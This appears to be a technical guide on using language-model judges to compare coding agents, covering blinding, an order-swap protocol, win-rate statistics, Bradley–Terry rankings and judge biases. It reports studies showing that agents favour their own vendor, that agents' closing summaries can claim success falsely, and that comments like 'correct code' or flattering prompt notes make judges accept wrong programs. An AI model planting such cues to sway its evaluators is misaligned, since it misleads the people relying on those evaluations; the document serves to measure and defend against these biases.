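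Allowing ties lets the judge report that two results are equally good, but also lets it avoid hard comparisons. A judge that must choose may detect a slight real difference, but when the results are equal it has to decide on something irrelevant, such as which came first. The order swap exposes much of this. It seems better to allow ties and define them narrowly, as pairs where the judge would be equally happy to merge either result. An answer from a session that could not open the files should not count as a tie.

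The judge should give its reasons before its verdict, because a language model writes its answer from beginning to end and the reasons can affect the verdict only if they come first. The order matters less with current models, which usually reason before they write anything visible. Reasoning can also lead a judge astray, as it did when Anthropic's evaluator argued away real faults. The main benefit of written reasons is that a person can check them, provided the judge names a file and line for each. Fluent reasons alone do little to show that a verdict is sound. Aly and colleagues warn that a judge with no basis for a decision still returns a confident verdict with an explanation.

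### Which model judges

If a good enough model is available from a developer whose models aren't being compared, it should be the judge, since judges may favour their own maker's models. The person running the comparison should name the judge rather than leave the choice to a coding agent. Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* tested Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, and Codex, running GPT-5.3, by asking them to design evaluation systems for 30 situations, such as certifying an election or examining a patent. With a free choice of judge, both nearly always chose their own model. When the prompt recommended a competitor, Claude Code still chose its own model 92% of the time, compared with 7% for the same Claude model without Claude Code.

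So someone who tells Claude Code to "have a fresh model compare these" will probably get Claude as the judge. The drop from 92% to 7% is also a reason to run the judge in a neutral harness, because a new session in a contestant's harness still starts with that harness's instructions.

Several judge models can find more defects than one model can. In Shopware's experiment, two of the GPT-5.6 models each found three of the seven known defects, but not the same three, while repeated runs of one model mostly found the same ones. The experiment covered only one codebase and ran most conditions once, but it suggests that adding a second model helps more than running extra sessions of the first.

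Each judge model must receive both results, because some models mark more strictly than others. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026), GPT-5 re-marked 30 pieces of work that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had already marked. GPT-5 gave higher scores to all three model families, by 0.67 points for Anthropic's code and 1.08 for Google's. If each judge had marked a different contestant, that gap would have looked like a difference in quality.

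A panel also lets researchers check how much the result depends on one company's judges. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to pushy users, had six models label the conversations, two each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It then recalculated the results three times, leaving out one company's models each time, and none of the significant differences between vendors disappeared. But a panel does not help with mistakes that all its members make.

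### Hiding who wrote the code

The judge should get plain files stripped of model and company names, branch names, commit authors, dates and messages, and any notes the agents left behind. *Conduct Under Pressure* used scrambled identifiers for this, so that a model could recognise its own work only by its style.

Small leaks of the answer in a judge's prompt are easy to miss. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) asked models which of two programs a named model had written. An early version of their prompt happened to list the two models in the same order as their programs, and most judges scored 86% to 99% from that clue alone.

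Naming the author of the code may have little effect by itself. Free Systems randomly labelled 25 Python snippets as written by Claude, Codex, a human or an unnamed author, and found no meaningful sign that either agent rated code higher when it carried its own maker's label. Both agents rated code labelled as human slightly higher. Still, removing the names takes almost no effort and rules out any effect they might have.

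Whether to show judges the agents' closing summaries is harder to decide, because an agent can announce that everything works when it does not. Li showed judges the agent's final message in a random half of cases and found no average effect on how often they accepted failing patches. But Li also cites work by Advani in which confident closing messages did mislead judges. A team may reasonably care about the summary, since it is part of what a user receives. It can ask about the summaries separately, after the judges have compared the code.

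Even with all this removed, the code may reveal which agent wrote it. Free Systems gave the two agents 25 programming tasks that required a call to an AI model, in files that did not yet use one. Claude Code chose Anthropic's library more than 80% of the time, and Codex chose OpenAI's almost every time. A judge that sees one program calling Claude and the other calling GPT can guess who wrote which, and hiding this would require rewriting the programs. Here too the harness caused much of the effect, since the same Claude model chose Anthropic's library only 22% of the time outside Claude Code.

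The habit extends to other services. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models whose makers own or are close to a cloud business, on tasks such as storage, messaging and speech. Six chose the affiliated company's services significantly more often than independent models did, by up to 18.8 percentage points when writing single pieces of code. In agentic work, the largest gap was 39.2 points. Claude was not among the models.

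Such giveaways are probably rarer in a bug fix to an established codebase than in a new project. In *Precedent or Intent?* (2026), Claude and GPT agents added to code whose conventions, such as how it named fields or returned errors, consistently differed from the agents' usual habits. The agents followed the existing conventions in 359 of 360 trials.

A program's style may still reveal which model wrote it, though the evidence is mixed. Barkhordar and Thapa removed comments, documentation and type hints from short programs and renamed the local variables. A simple trained classifier still picked out GPT-5's program from a pair 93% to 96% of the time. Language models were much worse at recognizing authorship. When shown a single unaltered program and asked whether they had written it, none did better than 58%, where guessing gives 50%. Most of those models were small or old, so a current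 judge may do better.

A wrong guess about who wrote the code can also bias a verdict. When GPT-5.3-Codex was asked which of two programs Claude Opus 4.6 had written, it was right only 7.8% of the time, apparently because it expected Claude to write documentation and Opus had written almost none. Stripping comments before judging would weaken such cues, but it would also remove comments that the comparison should reward, like the one in Fable's fix for Gradle. It is better to leave the code unchanged and ask a few new sessions to guess the authors after the verdicts are recorded. If their accuracy is far from 50% in either direction, the judges could probably tell the contestants apart.

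### A protocol for one pair

The following procedure uses one judge model and four sessions. X and Y are the contestants.

1. Copy the starting code and both results into a new folder as plain files, without Git history. Delete the agents' notes and summaries, and any instruction files for coding agents.
2. Run the same build and tests on both results. Save the output beside each result, with its diff.
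3. Make two copies of the folder. Name X's work "first" and Y's "second" in one copy, and swap the names in the other. Keep the key somewhere the judges cannot read.
4. Open two fresh sessions on each copy, with the same model, effort setting and prompt. Turn memory and web access off, make the files read-only, and let no session see another's answer.
5. Discard any session that ends without a valid verdict or in which a different model answered, and replace it with a new one in the same order.

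The prompt can be short:

> The folders "first" and "second" contain two attempts at the task below. Both started from the code in "base". Which would you rather merge?
>
> Start with the diffs and the test output, then open any other file you need. Consider, in this order: whether the change does what the task asks, whether it breaks anything else, and how easy it will be to maintain. Do not reward length. Count extra changes against an attempt if they add risk or work for the reviewer.
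>
> Describe the differences that matter most, with a file and line for each. Then end with one word on its own line: FIRST, SECOND or TIE. Answer TIE only if you would be equally happy to merge either.
>
> Task: [the exact prompt that both contestants received]

The experimenter uses the key to translate each verdict into a vote for X, a vote for Y or a tie. A contestant wins the pair if it gets at least three of the four votes; otherwise the pair is a tie. Since each order supplies only two votes, the winner must have won at least once in each position. A judge that always answers FIRST gives each contestant two votes, so the pair is a tie.

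The rule is weaker against a judge that guesses. If all four votes are coin flips, one side gets at least three of them in 10 of 16 cases, so a guessing judge would name a winner 62.5% of the time. Over many tasks, these false wins fall about equally on both contestants and pull the win rate towards 50%. They matter a great deal for a single pair, where it is wiser to trust only a 4–0 result, which guessing produces one time in eight.

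If each verdict independently had a 75% chance of being right, and no single verdict could be a tie, the rule would pick the better contestant 74% of the time, result in a tie 21% of the time, and pick the worse contestant 5% of the time, compared with 25% for a single verdict. But sessions of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real error rate will be higher than 5%.

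## From verdicts to a result

Suppose models A and B each do the same 40 tasks once. Four fresh sessions judge each pair of results under the protocol above, for 160 verdicts in total. A model needs at least three of the four votes to win a task. Model A wins 24 tasks, model B wins 12, and four are ties.

### The win rate and its margin of error

With a tie counted as half, A's win rate is (24 + 2)/40 = 65%. Another 40 tasks of the same sort would give a somewhat different figure, and the standard error estimates how different. To compute it, score each task 1 if A wins, 0 if B wins and 0.5 for a tie, then measure how far the 40 scores spread around their average:

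variance = [24 × (1 − 0.65)² + 12 × (0 − 0.65)² + 4 × (0.5 − 0.65)²] / 39 = 0.208

standard error = √(0.208/40) = 0.072, or about 7 percentage points

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this standard method for model evaluations in general. The 95% interval is the win rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, here about 51% to 79%. A is probably better, but the data are consistent with anything from a slight advantage to a large one.

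As a second check, the sign test drops the ties and assumes the models are equally good, so each of the 36 decided tasks is a coin toss. A split at least as lopsided as 24–12, in either direction, would then occur 6.5% of the time (p = 0.065). The result is not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, although the interval excludes 50%.

The two methods use nearly the same evidence but differ in their approximations. An even score of 50% is 2.08 standard errors below 65%, which gives p = 0.037 on a normal curve. The interval takes its standard error from the observed scores, but the sign test uses the spread that two equal models would produce, which is slightly larger (7.5 points instead of 7.2). That raises p to 0.046. The rest of the gap comes from the sign test's exact count of whole tasks, which a smooth normal curve only approximates.

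At this sample size, neither method has exactly the 5% error rate it is supposed to have. The sign test is too strict. With 36 decided tasks, it needs a split of at least 25–11 to reach significance, and equal models produce one only 2.9% of the time. The normal interval is too lenient. In simulations for *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova found that with 100 questions, supposedly 95% intervals of this kind contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, also did badly on small samples. The paper recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which for A's share of the decided tasks runs from 50.3% to 79.8%.

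The better method also gives a p-value close to the significance threshold. If one of A's wins had gone to B, p would be 0.13, and if one of B's had gone to A, it would be 0.03. A is probably better, but the evidence is borderline. Choosing the test before seeing the results helps avoid the temptation to report whichever one gives a winner.

More tasks would settle the matter. Miller's sample-size formula, applied to win rates, is

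tasks needed = 7.85 × variance / d²

where d is the distance of the true win rate from 50%, and 7.85 is the value for detecting a difference four times in five at the 0.05 threshold. If A's true win rate is 65%, the comparison needs about 73 tasks. If it is 55%, it needs about 700, which few teams can afford.

A report should give the number of wins, losses and ties as well as the win rate. Twelve wins, no losses and 28 ties also give a win rate of 65%. The sign test then gives p = 0.0005, so A is clearly better where the models differ, but on 70% of tasks it makes no difference which one the team uses.

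### Forty tasks, not 160

The usual mistake is to do these calculations on individual verdicts rather than tasks. Suppose the four sessions agreed on every task, so that A got 96 verdicts and B got 48, with 16 ties. The win rate is still 65%, but a borderline result now looks overwhelming, because the standard error falls to 3.6 points, the interval narrows to 58–72%, and the sign test gives p of about 0.0001.

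The interval is half as wide because the calculation assumes four times as much data, and √4 = 2. But the 120 extra verdicts are on the same 40 pairs of programs. If those tasks happened to suit A, that luck skews every session's verdicts toward A.

Extra sessions average out only some of a judge's randomness. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that ten ratings of one item by the same model carry as much information as one or two independent ratings. If ρ is the correlation between ratings, N ratings are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. The study's median result implies a ρ of about 0.7, so four sessions are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones.

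Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the same mistake on code. Sixteen models attempted 99 LeetCode programming problems five times each. Pooling all the runs made the intervals about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours in the ranking were too close to separate. Even unlimited reruns would have narrowed the median model's interval by only 14%. The study repeated the contestants' runs, not the judges', but the same calculation applies to both.

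The pooled intervals were also about twice as wide as they should have been for anyone who cared only about those 99 problems, because the choice of problems then adds no uncertainty. Most teams, though, care about future work.

Giving each task one score fixes this. The score can be a win, loss or tie, as above, or the average of the four verdicts, which keeps 4–0 distinct from 3–1. The standard error then comes from the 40 task scores.

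If a team splits ten features into four tasks each, and the same model tends to win the tasks within a feature, the team has closer to ten independent results than to 40. Miller recommends using a clustered standard error, which accounts for this grouping. On one reading-comprehension benchmark, the clustered error was three times the ordinary one.

None of these intervals covers a judge's systematic errors. If the judges like A's style for reasons that don't matter, adding tasks only narrows the interval around the wrong number. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, shows that significance tests on raw judge scores can produce false findings even when the judge agrees well with people, and corrects for this with a sample of human ratings.

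### A near-tie among nine frameworks

*Nine Claude Code frameworks, three tasks, three judges* (2026) shows how to report a result too close to call. The April comparison tested plain Claude Code against eight sets of add-ons, such as skill packs and multi-agent systems, all running Claude Opus 4.6. Each set-up built a feature, fixed a bug and refactored some code in one TypeScript repository. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-plus then marked each result separately out of 200, without knowing which set-up produced it.

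After 756 judgments, the intervals of the top four overlapped on every task. The site called this a statistical tie in its headline and advised readers to "read the intervals, not the ranks". Plain Claude Code was among the four, so the comparison gave no good evidence that any add-on improved the code.

In the accompanying paper, *AI Coding Tool Benchmark*, Tran (2026) reports that first and second place swapped after a third round of judging on two of the tasks. Tran also admits that the intervals treat repeated judgments of the same code as independent. On the bug fix, each set-up's 18 judgments covered only two attempts. Correct intervals would be wider, which strengthens the case for a tie and weakens the paper's claims of a difference.

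The paper still says, incorrectly, that the intervals for the top four overlap on every task. In its updated bug-fix table, the interval for the leading add-on (178.9 to 182.7) lies entirely above that of plain Claude Code (171.5 to 178.1). Each had two attempts, so the gap is weak evidence of a real difference.

Checking whether two contestants' intervals overlap is a rough test. Arawjo warns that reading overlapping error bars by eye does not establish whether the top contestant is really the best. Two intervals can overlap slightly even when the contestants clearly differ, particularly if both did the same tasks. An interval for the difference itself avoids this problem, and in a head-to-head comparison the win rate's interval already measures that difference.

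The May follow-up, *Eight Claude Code setups, three tasks, five judges* (2026), collected 1,080 judgments but still used only three tasks. No setup finished in the top two on all three, and the site chose not to present an overall ranking as its main result. Plain Claude Code came first on the refactoring task.

### Ranking more than two contestants

When three or more contestants meet in pairs, researchers often combine the results with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each contestant i a positive strength s_i, such that

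P(i beats j) = s_i/(s_i + s_j)

Only the ratios of strengths matter. A beats B 65% of the time, so A is 65/35 = 1.86 times as strong as B. If B beats a third model, C, 65% of the time, A is 1.86² = 3.45 times as strong as C and should beat it 3.45/4.45 = 78% of the time. With real data, a program finds the strengths that make the observed results most probable. Ties can count as half a win for each side, as in *RankJudge* (2026), which also computes uncertainty intervals that account for related comparisons.

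Elo ratings use the same curve as Bradley–Terry but change after every match, so they depend on the order of the matches. Bradley–Terry fits all the results at once. If every pair has met equally often, it ranks the contestants in the same order as their win rates, so it would not have changed the ranking in Maman's comparison. It is more useful when some pairs meet more often than others, because a high win rate may then come from facing weak opponents.

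The Bradley–Terry model gives each contestant a single strength that applies against every opponent. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A must therefore usually beat C. Suppose instead that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 65% of the time. With 40 tasks per pairing, each contestant has the equivalent of 40 wins in 80 tasks. Bradley–Terry then gives all three the same strength and predicts a 50% win rate for every pairing, although the actual rate was 65% to 35%. A report should print the win rate for every pair beside the ranking so that readers can see such cycles.

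Many circles are noise. A judge that picks winners at random will put three outputs in a circle a quarter of the time. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two older judges produced circles on general chatbot instructions. GPT-3.5-Turbo did so on 21% to 23% of instructions, not much better than guessing. GPT-4-Turbo did so on 4% when the three models being compared clearly differed and 8% when they were similar.

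After averaging over all the instructions, there were no cycles among the 20 models in which A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. But the win rates of A over B and B over C still did not reliably predict the win rate of A over C. When each model was compared only with one fixed baseline, the ranking depended on which baseline the researchers chose. Comparing every pair of models and fitting Bradley–Terry scores slightly raised the ranking's correlation with that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers, from 0.950 to 0.964.

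Ties can also make a judge's verdicts look circular. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites a finding that ties cause 85% to 90% of such inconsistencies. For example, a judge may call A and B equal, and B and C equal, but prefer A to C. This isn't necessarily an error, because two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

Other circles reflect real differences in what the models do well, so a single ranking is the wrong summary. A ranking can hide such differences even without a circle. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) constructs two groups of users whose preferences among six models produce identical pairwise results. In one group, 40% of users rank model f first and the rest rank it last. In the other, everyone ranks it fourth. Bradley–Terry puts f last for both groups. The same can happen across tasks, so a team should check whether the lowest-ranked model is the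 best one for a particular kind of task, such as database work.

### Whether these rankings match accuracy

A ranking built from judges' preferences might reflect only what the judges find appealing. In *Correct Looks Better*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Remeli and Hardt (2026) tested this on five knowledge, mathematics and reasoning benchmarks with known answers. They removed the options from multiple-choice questions so that models had to write out their answers. The small open model gpt-oss-20b judged pairs of answers to the same question without seeing the solution, choosing the one it was more confident was correct. They then fitted Bradley–Terry to its choices and compared the resulting ranking with the models' accuracy.

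On four benchmarks, only 6% to 9% of model pairs came out in the wrong order. For the 12 models on MMLU-Pro, that is four pairs out of 66. On the fifth, SimpleQA, where the judge answered only 4.9% of the questions correctly, 20% of pairs were in the wrong order. That rose to 38% when the same judge marked each answer separately as right or wrong. Comparing answers therefore helped a weak judge, though one of the four weak judges did better when marking answers separately. The much stronger o3 also did slightly better that way on average.

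The agreement is surprising because in almost 60% of the comparisons both answers were right or both were wrong. Rankings from those comparisons alone still put 84% of model pairs in the correct order. This is partly because weaker models more often kept repeating themselves after giving their answer, which made the judge less likely to choose them. When Remeli and Hardt added such repetition to an answer, its chance of winning fell from 65% to 29%. The repetition had no detectable effect when only one of the two answers was correct.

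The study is good evidence that judges' preferences can rank a broad field of models by accuracy, but much weaker evidence that they can rank two coding models of similar ability. None of the benchmarks required writing a program, and every question had a definite answer. The main analysis also left out models within one percentage point of another's accuracy. Restoring them on one benchmark lowered the agreement only slightly, but that ranking still covered 41 models. A bias of a few points will rarely reorder models that are far apart. In the 40-task example, however, the interval begins at 51%, so at that lower end the same bias could account for all of A's apparent lead over an even contest.

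## Answer order, prompt wording and code style

A judge can favour a program for reasons unrelated to its quality or author. It may prefer whichever program comes first, or rate a program higher because of a flattering note in the prompt or long variable names. Judging each pair twice, with the order swapped, balances out a preference for one position, because each program appears there once. It doesn't correct for biases caused by the code itself, such as its variable names, because the code is the same in both orders.

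### Answer order

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how answer order affects the judging of code. It used 5,352 pairs of answers to programming tasks, each with one answer that passed the tests and one that failed, and 26 judges had to pick the right one without running anything. Moving the right answer to the other position changed a judge's accuracy by up to 14 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to choose the second answer. Qwen3-32B was more accurate with the right answer first when it judged new programs, but second when it judged repairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected.

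Those judges are now old, but some newer ones are no better. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries instead of code, order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's choice on 908 samples. It picked whichever summary came second on 794 of them, and whichever came first on only one. Order affected DeepSeek V4-Flash's choice on only 142 samples. For code, *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) found order gaps of 8% to 24% in general-purpose judges. The direction of the bias varies between models, and even between tasks, so nobody can correct for it by assuming that judges favor the first answer.

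Answer order has the strongest effect when the two outputs are close in quality, presumably because little else separates them. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) notes that its order check used two models of clearly different strength, so it could have missed a bias that matters for closer pairs. A team should test its judge on pairs about as close in quality as the ones it wants to compare.

The usual remedy, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends, is to record a tie when the verdict changes with the order. A judge that always answers FIRST therefore ties every pair. These ties are fair to both contestants, but they look the same as ties from a judge that studied both programs and found them equally good.

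Simple arithmetic from *The Format is the Filter* (2026) tells the two apart. Score a verdict +1 for FIRST, −1 for SECOND and 0 for TIE. Call the score v₁ when contestant X comes first and v₂ after the swap. Then

preference for X = (v₁ − v₂)/2

preference for the first position = (v₁ + v₂)/2

The judge that always answers FIRST has a preference of 0 for X and 1 for the first position. A judge that answers TIE twice has a preference of 0 for both.

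Position bias is hard to see if the final count records verdicts that change with answer order simply as ties. Over 40 tasks, the judge that always answers FIRST produces 40 ties, a win rate of 50% and a standard error of zero, which looks like a precise finding that the models are equal. A partly biased judge is harder to spot. In the example where A won 24 tasks, B won 12 and four were ties, suppose the judge had gone by position on half of the decided tasks. A would then have about 12 wins, B six, and 22 tasks would be ties. A's win rate would drop from 65% to 57.5%, and p on the sign test would rise from 0.065 to 0.24. The standard error would fall from 7.2 points to 5.2, even though the judge had supplied less information.

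In *OSCAR*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculated how much information a position-biased judge loses even when it sees every pair in both orders. In their model, position multiplies the odds of a choice. Suppose a judge would pick the better of two programs 75% of the time (odds of 3 to 1) if order had no effect, but picks the first of two equally good programs 90% of the time (9 to 1). When the better program comes first, its odds are 3 × 9, or 27 to 1, so it gets 96% of the votes. When it comes second, its odds are 3 ÷ 9, or 1 to 3, so it gets 25%. Over both orders, it gets 61% of the votes instead of 75%.

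For programs of nearly equal quality, the judge's measured sensitivity to quality is multiplied by about 1 − D², where D is the rate at which it picks the first of two equally good programs minus the rate at which it picks the second. If a judge picks the first program 90% of the time, D is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and only 36% of the sensitivity is left. The formula closely matched the losses that Liu and colleagues measured in 15 judges. Averaging over both orders kept 93% of the sensitivity for the median judge but only 54% for Llama 4 Scout. One judge, a version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, chose the first answer more than 99% of the time, so averaging over both orders cannot recover its preference between the programs.

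In the same model, if the two verdicts are independent and a changed verdict counts as a tie, the better program in the example wins 24% of the time, loses 3% and ties 73%. Without the order effect, it would win 56%, lose 6% and tie 38%. It wins about nine out of ten decided pairs in both cases, so wins and losses that stay the same after a swap are about as reliable as they would be without the order effect. There are far fewer of them, though, and counting each tie as half a win pulls the win rate towards 50%.

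A report should therefore list verdicts that changed with the order separately from real ties. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) lists the pairs its judge could not resolve instead of averaging them, but it groups reversed verdicts with ties. If many verdicts reverse, the best remedy is another judge. Adding tasks also helps but requires more runs and judging. A third option is to record which output came first and estimate the position effect together with the contestants' strengths. When Liu and colleagues did this with the MT-Bench data, GPT-4 replaced Claude-v1 at the top of the ranking, which matched the human votes.

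The share of verdicts that stay the same when the answer order is swapped is also a poor way to choose a judge that may call ties, since a judge that always answers TIE is perfectly consistent. In *mimeo* (2026), Grok 4.6 gave matching verdicts on quality for 60% to 70% of swapped pairs. The paper warns against comparing such figures with 50%. A judge that picked among the three possible verdicts at random would match itself only a third of the time.

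### Notes in the judge's prompt

In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) tested how much a judge's prompt can change its verdict when the code stays the same. They used the CodeJudgeBench pairs, which cover writing programs (2,103 pairs), repairing them (2,409) and writing unit tests (840). They swapped the order of the answers and also added one of 11 short notes to the prompt. The notes contained no evidence about whether the code worked, and most described the first answer in more flattering terms than the second. One note described the first as "a refined revision" and the second as the original draft. In another, the first assistant had a confident tone and the second a hesitant one.

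The judges were two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, and an unspecified GPT model. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in the program-writing task in which each judge picked the right program. The note always described the first program, whether or not it was the right one. To save money, the researchers tested GPT only with the right program first.

| Note about the first program | Coder-3B, right one first | Coder-3B, right one second | Qwen3-4B, right one first | Qwen3-4B, right one second | GPT, right one first |
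|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 44 | 68 | 75 | 80 |
| Confident tone | 93 | 8 | 76 | 67 | 89 |
| Refined revision | 87 | 17 | 77 | 65 | 89 |
| Long and detailed | 30 | 72 | 58 | 80 | 70 |

The high scores do not mean better judging. With the note about tone, Coder-3B chose the first program about 92% of the time, whether or not that program was correct. Praise for length made all three judges choose the first program less often. GPT's accuracy fell most on unit tests, from 77% to 61%, with a note about "rich formatting and engaging trivia". GPT's gains are harder to interpret because it saw the programs in only one order, so they could reflect either better judgment or a stronger preference for the first program.

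In one example, a note seems to have changed how much weight Qwen3-4B gave to two legitimate concerns. Without a note, it chose the second program, which was slow but thorough, and its stated reason was that the first checked only the 1,000 most likely candidates. When a note credited the first program with step-by-step reasoning, it chose the first, and its stated reason was that the second was too slow.

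*Bias in the Loop* warns in its abstract that such effects can change model rankings, but it never ranked the models that wrote the code, and the reversals in its results are between judges. With the correct program first, Qwen3-4B was more accurate than Coder-3B when there was no note (68% against 61%), but less accurate with the note about tone (76% against 93%). A bias this large could probably reorder the models that wrote the code too, though that is an inference.

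The two open judges are also much weaker than anything a team would use today. Averaged over both orders, Coder-3B was right 50% to 53% of the time in every row of the table, barely better than guessing. Qwen3-4B returned a valid verdict in 44% of all cases, and its accuracy figures leave out the rest. GPT's results are more relevant, and the notes in the table changed its accuracy by about ten points.

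Qwen3-4B's average over both orders stayed between 69% and 72% because the researchers swapped the programs but left the note with the first position. The note therefore helped the right program in one order and hurt it in the other. In a real comparison, a contestant's confident closing summary stays with its code when the order is swapped. The summary would favour that contestant in every session, and all four verdicts might agree.

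The note about formatting and trivia made GPT less accurate but more consistent. When asked twice, GPT gave the same verdict on 82% of the unit-test pairs with the note and 70% without a note, so repeating the question does not reveal the loss of accuracy either.

The simplest remedy is a neutral prompt like the one in the protocol, which describes both programs in the same words. Telling the judge to ignore presentation is less satisfactory. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, tried this with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash on answers to factual questions. When two answers had the same content, GPT-5.5 chose the one with source labels 86% of the time. Strict instructions to ignore the labels removed the preference, and all three judges still distinguished right answers from wrong ones at least 93% of the time.

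But the instructions also made the judges miss real differences. In 100 further pairs, both answers were correct but one left out a step of the supporting evidence, and human annotators preferred the complete one in 91. Under the strictest prompt, which required ties, GPT-5.5 chose the more complete answer only 2% of the time, and the other two judges 11% to 15%. Nearly all the other verdicts were ties. The judges missed fewer differences under a milder instruction to put correctness first, with Claude still choosing the more complete answer 72% of the time and DeepSeek 79%.

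Two programs that both pass their tests are much like those pairs, so a team that tells its judge to ignore style may get ties where reviewers would see a difference. The team should first try the prompt on a few pairs that people have found to differ. Another approach used one call to rewrite both answers as plain records of their content and a second call to compare the records. It recovered 97% to 100% of the lost verdicts from the same three judges, but it cost more than five times as much, and for code the rewriting could easily lose the detail that matters.

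### The author's name

A small experiment in 2026 kept the code the same and changed only the name in a "submitted by" line. Three open-weight models, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, reviewed 63 Python functions, each in a clean version and a version with a planted bug. The reviewer had to choose between merging the code and testing it first. Testing took three minutes, and merging a bug lost two hours.

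The name credited with the code affected each reviewer's decisions differently. Crediting the code to Claude Opus 4.6 raised Qwen's probability of merging by 19 percentage points compared with no name. Any name at all made gpt-oss more cautious. The label "an external assistant", which has no reputation, lowered its probability of merging by 20 points, and Gemma names changed 34 of its 126 decisions from merge to test. The three reviewers shared no ranking of the names, so they had not simply learned the order of one public leaderboard. An invented model name raised Qwen's probability of merging by 8 points when the instructions were in English and lowered it by 2 when they were in Polish.

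The reviewers ran with reasoning switched off and saw one program at a time, and the experimenter checked only ten of the programs by hand. A current judge that reasons before it answers may be less affected by a label. Free Systems found no meaningful effect in its small relabelling test. In *Bias in the Loop*, when the right answer came first, crediting it to "AlphaCode2" raised GPT's accuracy on repairs from 83% to 86% but lowered it on unit tests from 77% to 63%.

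The direction of a name's effect is therefore hard to predict, but hiding the names prevents it.

### Comments, variable names and unused code

Cues inside the program are harder to remove. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (EACL 2026), Moon, Hwang and colleagues made six kinds of change that don't affect a program's behaviour. They used 200 contest problems per language in C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go, with one correct and one incorrect human solution to each problem. They deleted all the original comments, then asked judges whether each program was correct.

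The table shows, for two of the judges, the percentage of Python programs each accepted. A good judge's first figure would be high and its second low, and neither would change from row to row.

| Change | GPT-4o: right / wrong programs accepted | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: right / wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 / 37 | 64 / 19 |
| Comment: "correct code" | 92 / 49 | 83 / 35 |
| Comment: an expert wrote this | 85 / 39 | 63 / 19 |
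| Comment: a beginner wrote this | 80 / 29 | 53 / 13 |
| Comments that misdescribe the task | 61 / 18 | 49 / 15 |
| Variables renamed to 24 random letters | 87 / 45 | 73 / 31 |
| An unused function added | 78 / 33 | 61 / 20 |

In most rows, the two figures rise or fall together, so the changes made the judges more lenient or more strict without making them better at telling right programs from wrong ones. The two-word comment "correct code" nearly doubled the share of wrong programs that Claude accepted. Comments that misdescribed the task had the largest effect in the other direction, cutting the share of right Java programs that GPT-4o accepted by 27 points. The claim to be an expert had little effect on either judge. The average shift was similar in all five languages, ranging from 7.4 to 8.0 points.

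Variable names have the strangest effect, because random letters make code harder for people to read. Moon and colleagues tested random names of 1 to 48 letters with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge. Single-letter names made it slightly stricter, but names of two or more letters made it more lenient, and the effect grew with length. They suggest that judges take long names as a sign of sophistication. A more mundane explanation is that random names make bugs harder to find, and a judge that finds no bug accepts the program. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because under either one the judge would accept more programs, both correct and incorrect.

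Adding one unused function to a program had no consistent effect. Adding eight raised the share of correct programs that Gemini accepted from 80% to 89%, and the share of incorrect ones from 37% to 53%. The eight functions also made the programs about five times as long, so the effect may reflect the known preference for length.

Asking the judge to write test cases before deciding did not work well as a remedy, even though tests should draw attention to what the code does. With Gemini on Python, the average shift fell from 8.4 points to 4.1 on wrong programs, but only from 5.2 to 4.2 on right ones. The "correct code" comment still raised acceptance of right programs by 8 points and of wrong ones by 7. The judge's accuracy on the unaltered programs also fell, from 72% to 67%. A comment cannot change the output of a test that has actually run, which is a good reason to give every judge that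 output.

Deleting all comments would remove four of the six cues, but average accuracy fell from 70.3% to 69.3% when Jiang and colleagues stripped comments from code. A reasonable compromise is to search both results for lines that vouch for the code or describe its author, and delete only those lines from the judge's copy.

### Coding style

Agents rarely label a broken function "correct code", but each has its own habits, and a judge biased towards those habits will reward them on every task. Faros AI's *The effort halo*, published in July 2026, tried to measure this bias. Faros sells engineering analytics, including a service that uses the study's judge to compare coding models on a customer's past work. It therefore has a commercial interest in finding that the bias can be measured and corrected, although publishing a fault in its own judge makes it somewhat more credible.

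In Faros's system, one model explores the repository and writes a weighted checklist for the task. A second model scores each patch against the checklist from 0 to 1, without running the code or knowing who wrote it. Seven models attempted 217 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, and Faros looked only at patches that failed the benchmark's tests, to separate style from success. The models' average scores on these patches ranged from 0.68 to 0.87. Averages still differed among patches that passed none of the tests. There, a model that had solved only 16% of the tasks had the highest average, 0.86, ahead of one that had solved 33%.

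Patches from the same model also scored differently in different harnesses. On SWE-bench Verified, failed patches by Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 0.68 in the Agentless harness and 0.47 in SWE-agent, while those by GPT-4o averaged 0.61 and 0.40. Among four newer systems that solved 58% to 68% of the tasks, scores on completely failed patches differed by 0.10 and did not follow the systems' order of ability.

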